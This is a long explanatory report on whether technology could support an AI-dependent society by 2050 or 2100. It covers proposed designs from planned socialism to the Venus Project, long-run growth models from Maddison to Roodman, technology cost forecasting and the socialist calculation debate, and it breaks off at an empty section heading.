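# Will technology be able to support an AI-dependent society by 2050 or 2100, and how does the risk of global catastrophe affect the forecast?

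## What does the forecast claim?

An AI-dependent society is one whose production, administration or both could not continue as designed if its AI systems stopped. No country fits that description today, but people have been designing such societies on paper for decades. *Looking Forward* (1969), by Fresco and Keyes, has chapters on home life in the twenty-first century and on a "cybernated industrial complex", meaning industry controlled by computers. Later designs come from socialists, futurists and systems theorists who disagree about money, democracy and ownership, but who all expect computers to plan production, networks to carry the information, and machines to do much or nearly all of the work. They often expect this by 2050 or 2100, barring catastrophe.

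### The argument in three steps

Arguments about the distant future tend to hide their assumptions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that debates over long-range policy, on climate change or nuclear waste for instance, often lean on unstated views of where humanity is going. The case for an AI-dependent society has the same habit, so it helps to write it out:

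1. Technology has accelerated for about five centuries.
2. So the computing, the information exchange and the AI that a highly automated society needs will exist by 2050, or by 2100 at the latest.
3. This will happen unless a global cataclysm intervenes.

The argument combines pieces from most of the designers. Some designers leave out the history because they think the machines already exist.

Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, gives the fullest defence of the acceleration in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007). Heylighen describes how the time needed to circle the globe fell from more than two years for Magellan's ships in the sixteenth century to 80 days in Jules Verne's nineteenth-century account, two weeks by plane in 1945 and less than a day by supersonic aircraft. He argues that competition drives the trend, because whoever gets more output from less input forces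 rivals to copy the method or give up, and that each gain speeds up the next, because better tools make it quicker to develop, test and spread new ideas.

The forecast depends mostly on the step from a general acceleration in technology to particular machines by a particular year. Technology can speed up overall without every machine advancing. Supersonic travel is itself an example, since Concorde stopped flying in 2003 and its passengers went back to slower planes. It is also unclear what follows a period of acceleration. Holden Karnofsky, on the blog Cold Takes, agrees that growth has sped up greatly and takes this as a reason not to plan on the pattern continuing. The galaxy does not have enough atoms to sustain today's rate of growth for even another 10,000 years. Karnofsky therefore tells readers to expect stagnation, explosion or collapse, and only an explosion would clearly produce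 the designers' machines on time.

### Five designs and what they need

The least demanding design is computer-planned socialism. In *Towards a New Socialism*, Cockshott and Cottrell (1993) responded to the failure of the Soviet system by proposing a planned economy based on efficient planning and radical democracy. People would still work for pay, and citizens would decide the large questions, such as how much of their combined labour goes into investment. Computers would calculate the labour content of every product and help draw up a detailed plan, which planners would adjust to keep production in line with consumer preferences.

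This requires technology to solve a very large calculation often enough to be useful, and to gather accurate figures from every workplace. Cockshott and Cottrell thought the supercomputers of their day could do the calculation. They treat gathering the figures as partly a human problem, since people need a reason to report accurately. The World Socialist Movement's *Computers under socialism* similarly divides the work between people and computers, with a system that senses needs and monitors production and may "recommend and comment but not dictate".

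The Venus Project, an organisation in Florida, goes much further. It wants to replace money with a "resource-based economy", which would distribute goods according to a survey of what people need and what the planet can supply. Fresco (2007), in *Designing the Future*, compares the control system to the nerves that run the body without conscious thought. Probes in the soil would track water and nutrients and act on the readings. An automated inventory would connect factories to distribution centres, and automated systems would assemble whole cities from prefabricated sections. People would play "less and less of a role in decision-making" as machines took over managing all resources. Fresco also wants to automate most jobs as quickly as possible, and says the plan needs vast amounts of energy, from sources including geothermal heat, wind, tides and, eventually, fusion.

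The weak point here is judgement. A probe can measure how dry a field is, but the reading does not determine whether the water should go to that field or to a nearby town. Fresco replies that the answers become readily available once society makes everyone's well-being its mission, but this assumes that one person's well-being never competes with another's. The Venus Project's *What is the role of Cybernation as Decision Makers?* argues that computers can arrive at equitable decisions because they process trillions of bits per second, far beyond human capacity. Computers are that fast, but speed does not make their decisions equitable.

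Drawing on Marx, the British writer Aaron Bastani (2020) argues in *Marx was a Fully Automated Luxury Communist*, an excerpt from the book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, that competition forces firms to keep replacing labour with machines, and that under another system the same process would free people from work. Information, labour, energy and resources would become permanently cheaper, until work came to resemble play. This would require full automation, solar power and storage at almost no running cost, minerals from asteroids, gene editing, and animal products made without animals. Bastani does not present this as a prophecy; the book describes its subject as "a present that goes unacknowledged", as quoted in the review *Fully automated luxury barbarism*.

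In an abstract in P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen argues that the coming superhuman intelligence will be a "global brain" spread across all the people and devices that the Internet connects, rather than a single AI system. The model is an ant trail, on which ants that find food leave a scent that attracts more ants, so good routes grow stronger while poor ones fade. Links on the web already work a little like this, since useful pages collect more links and search engines rank them higher.

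Heylighen wants a network that automatically strengthens well-used paths and so learns to anticipate what its users want. This requires cheap Internet connections for nearly everyone, software that searches on people's behalf, and a shared system of categories so that programs can reason about what they find. In *The Global Brain* (2015), Heylighen expects the system to develop "a pragmatic version of the attributes of omniscience" within a few decades, along with three other attributes of God, but acknowledges many dangers along the way. The earlier paper describes the starting point more frankly, as an Internet that had grown too fast to develop rules for its users, resulting in confusion, information overload and cybercrime.

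The last design hands administration to AI. It comes from a November 2023 essay in a collection on life in 2040, published by Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University. The essayist pictures a handoff from a "chaotic human-run world" to one that AI operates. Before people could seriously consider it, they would need a scientific understanding of natural and artificial minds, an understanding of the Earth as a system of knowledge and information, and long experience with advanced infrastructure. The essayist thought there would be enough of each by 2040 to start the debate, but that any handoff before about 2080 would not be graceful. This is much more cautious than the Venus Project, which regards the necessary computers as available now.

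### Three degrees of dependence

These designs ask for such different things that a single yes or no about "the technology" would tell a reader very little. It is more useful to separate three degrees of dependence:

- (a) Computers plan production, while people work and decide. Cockshott and Cottrell's socialism belongs here.
- (b) AI does most mental work and routine administration. People still do much of the physical work. The handoff of administration needs at least this much.
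- (c) Machines do nearly all work, physical work included. Fresco and Bastani both need this.

The global brain does not fit the scheme neatly, because people remain part of the system's intelligence. It is closest to degree (b), since the network would do much of the searching, sorting and recommending that everyone relied on.

Degree (a) belongs on the scale because production could not continue as designed if the planning system stopped. Whether the system counts as AI is debatable, since this sort of planning is mostly arithmetic and few people in 1993 would have called it AI.

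Readers who last looked at AI a year or two ago will probably think degree (b) is further away than it is. As of December 2026, the best models work as agents, programs that carry out many-step tasks on their own, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But people still direct and review much of that work, and to reach degree (b), AI would have to handle most mental work and routine administration across a whole society, day after day.

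### What has to be supplied

Together, the designs need six things. The first is compute, the capacity to calculate, which engineers measure in operations per second or in total operations for a task.

| Requirement | What must hold | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Enough capacity to calculate the plan and to run the AI, at a tolerable cost | The plan in (a); the AI in (b) and (c) |
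| Electricity | Power for data centres, and for the machines that replace human muscle | (b), and more so (c) |
| Networks and data | Links to every workplace, and accurate, current figures to send over them | All three, starting with (a) |
| Machine judgement | AI that copes with unfamiliar cases and conflicting aims about as well as competent people do | (b) and (c) |
| Robots | Machines that can do physical work in untidy places such as homes, hospitals and building sites | (c) |
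| Reliability | Systems that keep running, withstand attack, and fail in ways that people can repair | All three, more with each degree |

A society needs every item for its degree of AI dependence at the same time, and a surplus of one does not make up for the lack of another. Extra compute, for example, does not help a hospital whose robots cannot lift a patient. If a design needed four things, each with an independent 80% chance of being ready by some date, the probability that all four would be ready is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. In practice the chances are not independent. Good AI could speed up the design of robots and power stations, which would raise the joint probability, while a shortage of electricity would hold back several items at once. Even so, being confident that each item will be ready does not justify the same confidence that all of them will be.

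### Feasibility, adoption and the word "unless"

A technology is feasible when it exists and works at a tolerable cost, whether or not anyone uses it. It is adopted when it is in wide use, which can come much later. For example, Heylighen points out that mobile phones and the web appeared at about the same time, but phones spread much faster, at least outside the United States, because they cost less than a computer with an Internet connection and were easier to learn.

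The three-step argument concerns feasibility, claiming that the machines "will exist". The designs must also be adopted by many people together. Someone can buy a mobile phone without waiting for the neighbours, but nobody can move alone into an economy without money. Mark Featherstone, in the review *Aaron Bastani, ‘Fully Automated Luxury Communism’*, identifies the lack of a theory of power and class struggle as a potential weakness of Bastani's book. This objection is about adoption. Cheap solar power may well arrive, but that would not settle who owns the panels or who benefits.

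A forecast can also be conditional, meaning that it applies only if a stated assumption is true. An unconditional forecast allows for everything that could prevent the event. Suppose a builder makes a conditional forecast, giving a 90% chance of finishing a kitchen by June if the tiles arrive on time. If there is a 20% chance that the tiles come late, and a late delivery cuts the chance of finishing by June to 10%, the unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%. The builder's 90% isn't wrong, but a family deciding when to move in should plan around the 74%.

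"Unless a global cataclysm intervenes" makes the forecast about society conditional in the same way. Even if every step of the argument is correct, the likelihood of an AI-dependent society also depends on how likely a cataclysm is and what would be left afterwards.

Bostrom has proposed a more general claim of the same form. EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states it as the hypothesis that humanity will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease. The conjecture has no date, so it cannot support a forecast for a particular year. Its condition could also fail without a cataclysm, for example if governments banned development or people lost interest in it. The three-step argument makes no exception for a peaceful halt, so if one kept the machines from existing in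 2100, the forecast would have been wrong.

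## What do five centuries of technological change show?

The three-step argument starts from five centuries of acceleration. Nobody can measure technology directly, so economists use stand-ins, usually total output (the value of everything the world produces in a year) or output per person. If people learn to do more with the same land and labour, at least one of these should rise.

Technology accelerates only if its growth rate rises. A rate such as 0.3% a year is easier to grasp as a doubling time, which is roughly 70 divided by the percentage. An economy growing at 2% a year, for example, doubles in about 35 years. When growth accelerates, doubling times keep getting shorter.

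### World output since 1500

The growth rates in this table are the standard long-run figures, from the economist Angus Maddison's *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003). The doubling times are calculated from these rates.

| Period | World output, growth per year | Doubling time | Output per person, growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.32% | 217 years | 0.05% | about 1,400 years |
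| 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 75 years | 0.54% | 129 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% | 33 years | 1.30% | 54 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82% | 38 years | 0.88% | 79 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90% | 14 years | 2.92% | 24 years |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05% | 23 years | 1.41% | 50 years |

World output grew about 150-fold between 1500 and 2001. Population grew 14-fold and output per person nearly 11-fold, so the two contributed about equally. Output per person rose by only 18% between 1500 and 1820. Nearly all the acceleration in growth came between 1820 and 1973, with an interruption for two world wars and the Depression. Growth after 1973 was slower than in the 25 years before.

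Newer figures show much the same pattern. A University of Groningen team continues Maddison's work with a database that now covers 169 countries. Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports that some places grew before 1820 but that the world economy began to accelerate only afterwards. It estimates that output per person rose by 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, or nearly 14-fold, which means it doubled about every 53 years. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that total output doubled between 2000 and 2019. That growth was slightly faster than in 1973–2001 but much slower than in the 1950s and 1960s.

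Whether economic growth appears to be speeding up or slowing down depends on the starting date. On Maddison's figures, output per person grew by an average of 0.5% a year from 1500 to 2001. The average rises to 1.2% if the period starts in 1820, 1.5% if it starts in 1870 and 2.1% if it starts in 1950, but falls to 1.4% if it starts in 1973. Growth therefore appears to have sped up over the five centuries as a whole, but slowed within the period since 1950.

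The early figures are also uncertain. Maddison warns that the evidence before 1820 is weaker and involves more conjecture. For instance, he puts China's output per person at exactly 600 dollars (at 1990 prices) in 1500, 1600, 1700 and 1820. Historians have even disagreed about the direction of change. Phelps Brown and Hopkins found that the real wages of building workers in southern England fell by 60% between 1500 and 1800, while Maddison estimates that British output per person more than doubled between 1500 and 1820. Maddison replies that building workers were only about 5% of the workforce in 1700, and that most historians now reject those wages as a guide to output. His reply is good, but a dispute this large is still a reason to be wary of fitting a precise curve through the period.

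### DeLong's index of useful knowledge

Output per person may not reflect improvements in technology. For most of history, when people learned to grow more food, more of their children survived and income per person stayed about the same. Technology could therefore improve for centuries without making the average person richer. The economist Thomas Malthus described this trap in 1798.

DeLong, in *The False Calm Before Steam*, gets round this by combining income with population:

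index = output per person × √population

If population quadruples while income per person stays the same, the index doubles. Using the square root of population is a compromise. Extra people make land and other resources scarcer, so supporting them at the same income takes better technology. But they also work, so using total output would overstate technological progress. DeLong is not firmly committed to the square root and describes the results as guesses.

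| Era | Growth of the index per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 8000–3000 BCE | 0.005% | about 14,000 years |
| 3000–1000 BCE | 0.030% | about 2,300 years |
| 1000 BCE–150 CE | 0.060% | about 1,200 years |
| 150–800 | 0.007% | about 10,000 years |
| 800–1500 | 0.056% | about 1,200 years |
| 1500–1770 | 0.17% | about 410 years |
| 1770–1870 | 0.33% | about 210 years |
| After 1870 | at least 2.1% | about 33 years |

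The index supports the designers better than output per person does, because its growth was already speeding up between 1500 and 1770. But progress nearly stopped for the 650 years after 150 CE, which is a reason for caution. The guesses are also rough, even for recent centuries. Elsewhere in the same essay, DeLong gives 0.45% a year as the rate before 1870, but the index rises from 0.71 in 1770 to 1.0 in 1870, which is 0.34% a year. The higher rate would double the index in about 150 years, the figure that a blog review of DeLong's book *Slouching Towards Utopia* quotes for this era.

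DeLong dates the main break in growth to 1870 and describes the jump as more or less discontinuous. It looks that sharp partly because of how he divides the period into eras. Applying the same formula to Maddison's figures gives growth of 0.2% a year for 1500–1820, 0.7% for 1820–1870, 1.7% for 1870–1913, 1.3% for 1913–1950, 3.9% for 1950–1973 and 2.2% for 1973–2001. The average since 1870 is indeed 2.1%, but growth began rising earlier, peaked after the Second World War and then fell part of the way back.

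DeLong, in *Slouching Tweetstorm*, attributes the break to three things that emerged around 1870: globalisation, the industrial research laboratory and the modern corporation. He also thinks the leading economies have been unable to get back near their old pace of growth since 2010. If institutions produced the fast growth, it depends on those institutions or better ones, and it is not guaranteed to continue on schedule.

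### Acceleration as a law

Some theorists think that the acceleration follows from how ideas spread. The best-known version is by the economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Suppose that each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, and that everyone else can copy the idea for free. Twice as many people then produce twice as many ideas, so the growth rate of technology, A, is proportional to population, P:

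(dA/dt) / A = g × P

Here g is a constant that stands for how inventive each person is. Now add Malthus. Output is A × P^α, with α below 1 because land is limited and each extra worker adds less than the last. If income per person stays at subsistence, better technology shows up as more people, and a little algebra gives the growth rate of population:

(dP/dt) / P = [g / (1 − α)] × P

So the larger the population, the faster it grows. Kremer tested this idea on places that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. Their populations ranked in the same order. This fits the idea, but four or five places is a small sample, and they differed in much besides population.

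Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage growth rate rises with size. Suppose a population takes 1,000 years to double. It now has twice as many inventors, so its growth rate is twice as high and the next doubling takes only 500 years. The one after takes 250 years, then 125, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite population. With ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes another 1,000 years, so the population remains finite at any date.

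Kremer's equation is one case of a more general one, in which the growth rate of some quantity y is s × y^B. The exponent B measures how strongly growth responds to size. It is 0 for exponential growth and 1 in Kremer's simple model. Starting from y₀, the solution is:

y = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B)

If B is above 0, the expression in brackets falls to zero after 1 / (B × today's growth rate) years, and y becomes infinite. With B = 1 and growth of 2% a year, this takes 50 years.

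In 1960, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted this equation to two thousand years of population figures and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Fertility began to fall soon after they published, and population growth dropped to about 1% a year, so the formula's assumption that more output leads to more people no longer held.

Roodman made a much more careful attempt, using world output since 10,000 BCE and a model that allows for random shocks such as epidemics. The preferred estimate of B is 0.55, which means each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before. The median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance in the model that no explosion ever happens is about 1 in 10^69. Roodman does not believe in infinite output, which is physically impossible, and suggests the result is a sign that the world economy is less stable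 than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look. Output might shoot up, most plausibly because of AI, or it might crash. In one of Roodman's simulations, growth uses up natural resources just as it explodes, and output falls to zero.

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a few sudden jumps with steady growth in between. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) summarises Hanson's account, in which the economy doubled every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years under industry. The jumps sped growth up about 280-fold and 60-fold. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to roughly three weeks to three months. Because Hanson expects steady growth before a jump, decades of ordinary growth would not count against this theory as they do against Roodman's. But the theory rests on only two jumps, which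 are weak evidence for predicting a third.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the broadest claim, which he calls the "law of accelerating returns". Each generation of technology provides the tools for making the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially. Kurzweil concluded that the twenty-first century would see roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His argument is close to Heylighen's, and it faces the problem of how to measure progress, which the economists' models mostly avoid.

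### Milestones and ancient statistics

Kurzweil's charts use milestones, such as the first tools, writing and the computer, and show the gaps between them shrinking. Max Roser's *Technology over the long run* (Our World in Data, 2023) uses a similar timeline. It begins with stone tools 3.4 million years ago, places the control of fire 2.4 million years later, and stretches the scale after 1800 to fit everything in. The timeline shows well how unusual modern life is, but it is much weaker evidence for a law of accelerating change, because someone had to choose the entries and people know far more about recent inventions than about ancient ones.

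Changing one date can move this kind of forecast by centuries. Roodman describes an early "law of acceleration" from 1947, in which François Meyer picked historical upswings in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years. If each later gap shrinks by the same proportion as the last one did, infinitely many upswings will have happened by the 2170s. Replacing 1100 with 1450, for the printing press, is at least as reasonable. The last two gaps then become about 2,000 and 300 years, and the same calculation gives 1803 instead of the 2170s.

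Theodore Modis, a physicist whose collected milestones Kurzweil used, objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that such lists depend heavily on personal judgement and that an S-curve, which levels off, can fit them as well as an explosion can. Kurzweil's plots can also mislead because they show the age of each milestone against the time to the next one. A milestone from 1,000 years ago cannot have a gap of more than 1,000 years after it, since the next one has already happened, so the gaps tend to shrink towards the present whatever the history was. Hutter, who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, also warns about the selection of data in Kurzweil's plots.

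Output and population figures avoid this problem but have others. Ben Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), argues that the figures for early history are too unreliable to show whether growth followed a smooth hyperbolic curve or came in a few distinct jumps. The database Roodman uses gives an uncertainty of 25% in either direction for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Roodman also assumes an income of 400 dollars a year for 10,000 BCE and before, and fills many later gaps by assuming that income rose along with population. As a result, income in his series falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think that average incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

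Scaling all the early figures down or up within their uncertainty moves Roodman's date of infinity only to 2050 or 2043, respectively. The model does much worse when Roodman fits it to other measures. With population data, the median explosion comes in 2175, and with output per person, the typical path explodes by 6600 BCE. A real law of technological growth ought to give more consistent results across closely related measures.

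### The slowdown

Recent growth is a more serious problem for the hyperbolic model because the recent data are reliable. Roodman finds that growth has fallen increasingly short of the model's predictions since 1960. Leaving out random shocks, the formula for the date of infinity implies that an explosion in 2047 with B = 0.55 would have required growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. Growth had averaged about 3.7% a year over the previous two decades.

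*The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (Robert Gordon, 2016) is the best-known account of the slowdown. American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.6% a year from 1970 to 2014. Gordon argues that electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water changed nearly every part of life, and that each could do so only once. Computers have changed less of it. His argument explains the past fairly well but is little help in predicting future inventions. An AI that could do most work would change at least as much of life as electricity did.

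Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, and it found similar patterns in farming and medicine. A steady trend can therefore depend on a rapidly growing workforce, and it should slow when that workforce stops growing.

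The fall in family size as people grew richer goes a long way towards explaining why hyperbolic growth stopped. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Roodman's, points out that if each idea is harder to find than the last, even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population. The same models allow growth to accelerate when higher output leads to more people, but they no longer predict acceleration once richer families have fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this to reconcile 10,000 years of acceleration in world output with about 150 years of steady growth in output per person in the leading economies.

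In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon questions even steady exponential growth. He finds that productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year, with new ideas adding to old ones instead of multiplying them. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, its growth rate falls from 2% to 1% by the time it reaches 200.

These three kinds of growth can look almost the same for decades. Suppose that an index of productivity stands at 100 in 2026 and is growing at 2% a year:

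| Kind of growth | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant amounts (Philippon) | 148 | 248 |
| Constant percentage | 161 | 433 |
| Hyperbolic, with B = 0.55 | 175 | about 2,100, with infinity in about 2117 |

By 2050 the highest figure is only 18% above the lowest, but by 2100 it is more than eight times as high. A forecast for 2100 that extrapolates from history therefore depends mostly on the choice of curve. History gives some reason to doubt the hyperbolic curve, but less help in choosing between the other two.

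Individual technologies usually slow down sooner than technology as a whole. Many follow an S-curve, starting slowly, improving rapidly, then levelling off as they approach some limit. The clock speed of ordinary computer processors rose quickly until the early 2000s, then nearly stopped rising because faster chips ran too hot. Engineers began putting several processors on each chip instead. Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off, but argues that a new one takes over each time. That has often happened, but expecting it to happen again means hoping for an invention that nobody has made yet, without knowing when it will arrive.

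### What if AI does the research?

One reply to Bloom and colleagues is that AI systems might do the research. In Kremer's model, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output further. That loop broke when families became smaller. If AI systems could do research, more output could buy more computers and therefore more researchers. The loop would then work again, with the number of researchers growing much faster than any human population can.

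*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates that AI research effort is growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing cost of each task is falling and the number of chips is rising. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. While AI contributes little, its growth barely changes the total. But if AI's effort ever equalled that of all human researchers and kept growing at anything like this pace, it would far exceed human effort within a year or two. The paper forecasts a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

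Hutter traces an older and more extreme version to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of research. When AIs do the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, for the same reason that Kremer's population explodes.

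Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find does not refute the reply, at least for chips. Research effort rose 18-fold over about 20 doublings, so each doubling needed roughly 15% more work than the last. If the AIs work twice as fast after each doubling, the next one still takes only about 58% as long, and the whole series finishes in just under five years instead of four.

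The argument depends much more on the assumption that research needs only thinking. A chip designer also needs a factory, which takes years to build, and a drug researcher needs patients, who take time to get better or worse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts this, and expects progress in mathematics and software to speed up more than drug development or particle physics. For the designs in this report, machine judgement would then probably improve faster than robots or power stations.

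The reply also doesn't support the three-step argument, in which the designers use past acceleration to show that capable AI is coming. If the reply is right, capable AI has to come before the acceleration can resume. The reply is far more serious than it was a decade ago, because AI already does a growing share of the research at the companies that build it. But that is direct evidence about AI, and anyone who finds it convincing has little need for the five centuries of history.

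### From a general trend to a particular machine

Even a perfect forecast of total output or knowledge would not settle whether technology could support an AI-dependent society. If DeLong's index kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would rise from 27 in 2024 to about 47 in 2050 and 130 in 2100. Nobody knows what value the index must reach before a robot can look after a frail person at home. The index is calculated only from incomes and populations, so two worlds with quite different machines could have the same value.

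Progress in a particular technology can stall even while the economy grows. Our World in Data notes that only 66 years separate the Wright brothers' first flight from the first Moon landing. But nobody went to the Moon between 1973 and 2001, although world output more than doubled, because governments had stopped paying for Moon missions. A forecast made in 1969 by extrapolating from the first flight and the Moon landing would have wrongly predicted that people would be living well beyond the Moon by the end of the century.

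The years of slower growth also brought the personal computer, the mobile phone and the web, so the slowdown is poor evidence that an AI-dependent society is impossible. The earlier acceleration is likewise poor evidence that one is coming. A general trend gives some reason to expect large changes in a century, but it isn't enough to predict which ones.

### Trends in single technologies

Forecasters can do better with a single technology that already exists and has a measurable cost. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies. They made forecasts from various past years, using only the figures available before each one, and compared them with what happened. Two rules did well. The slightly more accurate one was Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time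 total past production doubles, as manufacturers gain experience. The other was a generalised form of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, used the same sort of test on 53 technologies to work out how wrong such forecasts should be. In the simple version of their model, the logarithm of cost falls by a constant amount each year, plus or minus a random shock of typical size K. A forecaster has m years of data and wants to look τ years ahead. There are two sources of error:

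- The future shocks pile up. Over τ years they contribute K² × τ to the variance, the average squared error.
- The forecaster has also estimated the trend from limited data, so the slope is a little wrong. That mistake grows with every year ahead, and contributes K² × τ² / m.

The typical error is the square root of the sum:

error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

With 30 years of data, the wrong slope matters less than the shocks for the first 30 years ahead and more after that. This is one reason why a forecast for 2100 is much harder than one for 2050. Take a technology whose cost has fallen by about 10% a year for 30 years, with typical yearly shocks of 15%. If the model is right, the cost has about two chances in three of falling within the range in the last column:

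| Year | Fall in cost since 2026, on trend | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 2.7-fold | 1.6-fold to 4.7-fold |
| 2050 | 11-fold | 4-fold to 30-fold |
| 2100 | 1,600-fold | 150-fold to 18,000-fold |

The same error means that if the technology is on trend to become affordable in 2050, it could easily do so ten years earlier or later. If the trend points to 2100, the typical error is about 24 years. None of the historical laws has an error margin as well tested as these.

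These forecast ranges are still likely to be too narrow for 2100. Farmer and Lafond tested forecasts up to 20 years ahead, so a 74-year forecast depends on the model holding for far longer than anyone has checked. Technologies with long cost series are also mostly ones that succeeded, since nobody keeps decades of prices for a product that failed. Chips and solar panels have decades of prices behind them, so the method can help forecast the cost of compute and part of the electricity supply. It can't be applied to a robot that can do any job in a hospital, because nobody has sold one yet and there are no past prices to use.

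## How much computing would such a society need?

An AI-dependent society needs computing to plan its economy and to run enough AI to do the mental work it hands to machines. Running the AI takes far more computing, but the planning question is older. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether planners could calculate a plan at all.

### The socialist calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the argument. Suppose planners building a railway can either tunnel through a mountain or lay a longer track around it. In a market, the builder adds up the prices of steel, land and labour and picks the cheaper route. If the state owns all the steel and land, nobody trades them, so they have no prices and the planners cannot tell which route wastes less. Mises thought that counting hours of labour would not solve this, because it ignores the scarcity of everything else.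 Dapprich and Greenwood (2024), in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate*, stress that he applied this argument even to well-meaning planners who already knew which final goods society wanted.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find prices by trial and error. A planning board would announce a price for steel, and factory managers would treat it as given. The board would raise the price if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up. By 1967 Lange believed that a computer could solve the equations directly in less than a second. Cwik and Engelhardt (2023) point out in *Revisiting the Computation Problem* that he gave no argument for expecting such speed.

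Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, objected that planners would not have the equations, because knowledge of what a factory can make, or what a customer would accept as a substitute, is scattered among millions of people and changes daily. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone collecting it. If Hayek was right, faster computers hardly matter. Later Austrians drew that conclusion, but Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, disagree and argue that computing power was a real obstacle that technology has since removed.

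### OGAS and Cybersyn

Two governments considered using computers to run an economy before the technology was ready. From 1962, the Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network, later known as OGAS. Thousands of local computer centres would send production figures over telephone lines to about 200 regional centres and a main centre in Moscow, which would use them to draw up and adjust the economic plan. Glushkov also wanted electronic payments to replace cash. The finance ministry and the statistical administration fought over who would control the network, and in 1970 the leadership declined to fund it in full. Ministries built separate systems that mostly could not exchange data.

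Soviet planning therefore stayed coarse. Cockshott and Cottrell (1999) report in *Economic planning, computers and labor values* that the state planning committee balanced supply and demand for only about 2,000 goods in the mid-1980s. Other bodies brought the total to about 200,000, out of 24 million goods.

Project Cybersyn in Chile was smaller but got further. From 1971, the British management theorist Stafford Beer helped Salvador Allende's socialist government link nationalised factories to a computer in Santiago by telex, a system of networked teleprinters. Software checked each factory's figures for unusual changes and warned its managers. The warning went to a higher level only if the managers failed to fix the problem in time. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, officials used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where supplies were short. The project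 ended with the military coup of September 1973, before its control room was in regular use.

Neither project tested whether a computer could plan a whole economy. OGAS never existed as a national network, and Cybersyn did not try to calculate an optimal plan. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) values Cybersyn as an example of a feedback system, a more modest design in which people still made the decisions.

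### Adding up what a plan needs

Cottrell and Cockshott start from a table that lists how much of every product goes into making one unit of every other. If x is the total output of each product, d is what people finally use and A is the table, then:

x = Ax + d

Total output must cover both final use and the inputs that industry uses up. A computer can calculate it in repeated passes. Suppose that making goods uses up other goods worth half as much. To deliver 100 units to households, the economy must also make 50 units of inputs, 25 units of inputs for those inputs, and so on, for a total of 200. Each pass adds one more layer of inputs, and after 20 passes the total is accurate to about one part in a million. If inputs came to nine-tenths of output, the total would still be 12% too low after 20 passes, but only about 0.003% too low after 100.

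A table for ten million products has 10^14 cells, but most are empty, since no one needs ball bearings to bake bread. If each product has 100 direct inputs, a computer can store the billion filled cells and skip the rest. Counting one multiplication and addition as a single operation, 100 passes take:

10^7 products × 100 inputs × 100 passes = 10^11 operations

Cottrell and Cockshott calculated a running time of 17 minutes, assuming 20 passes on a supercomputer from the mid-1980s. The textbook method of elimination, which doesn't take advantage of the empty cells, would have taken the same machine 1.5 million years. The fastest supercomputers of the early 2020s, which do about 10^18 operations per second, could in theory finish the 100 passes in a ten-millionth of a second.

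Real machines are slower than this because they spend most of their time fetching numbers from memory. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) find in *D-PDLP* that memory speed, not arithmetic, limits this kind of calculation. Even so, a single modern AI chip could read the table 100 times in about a second.

### Choosing the best plan

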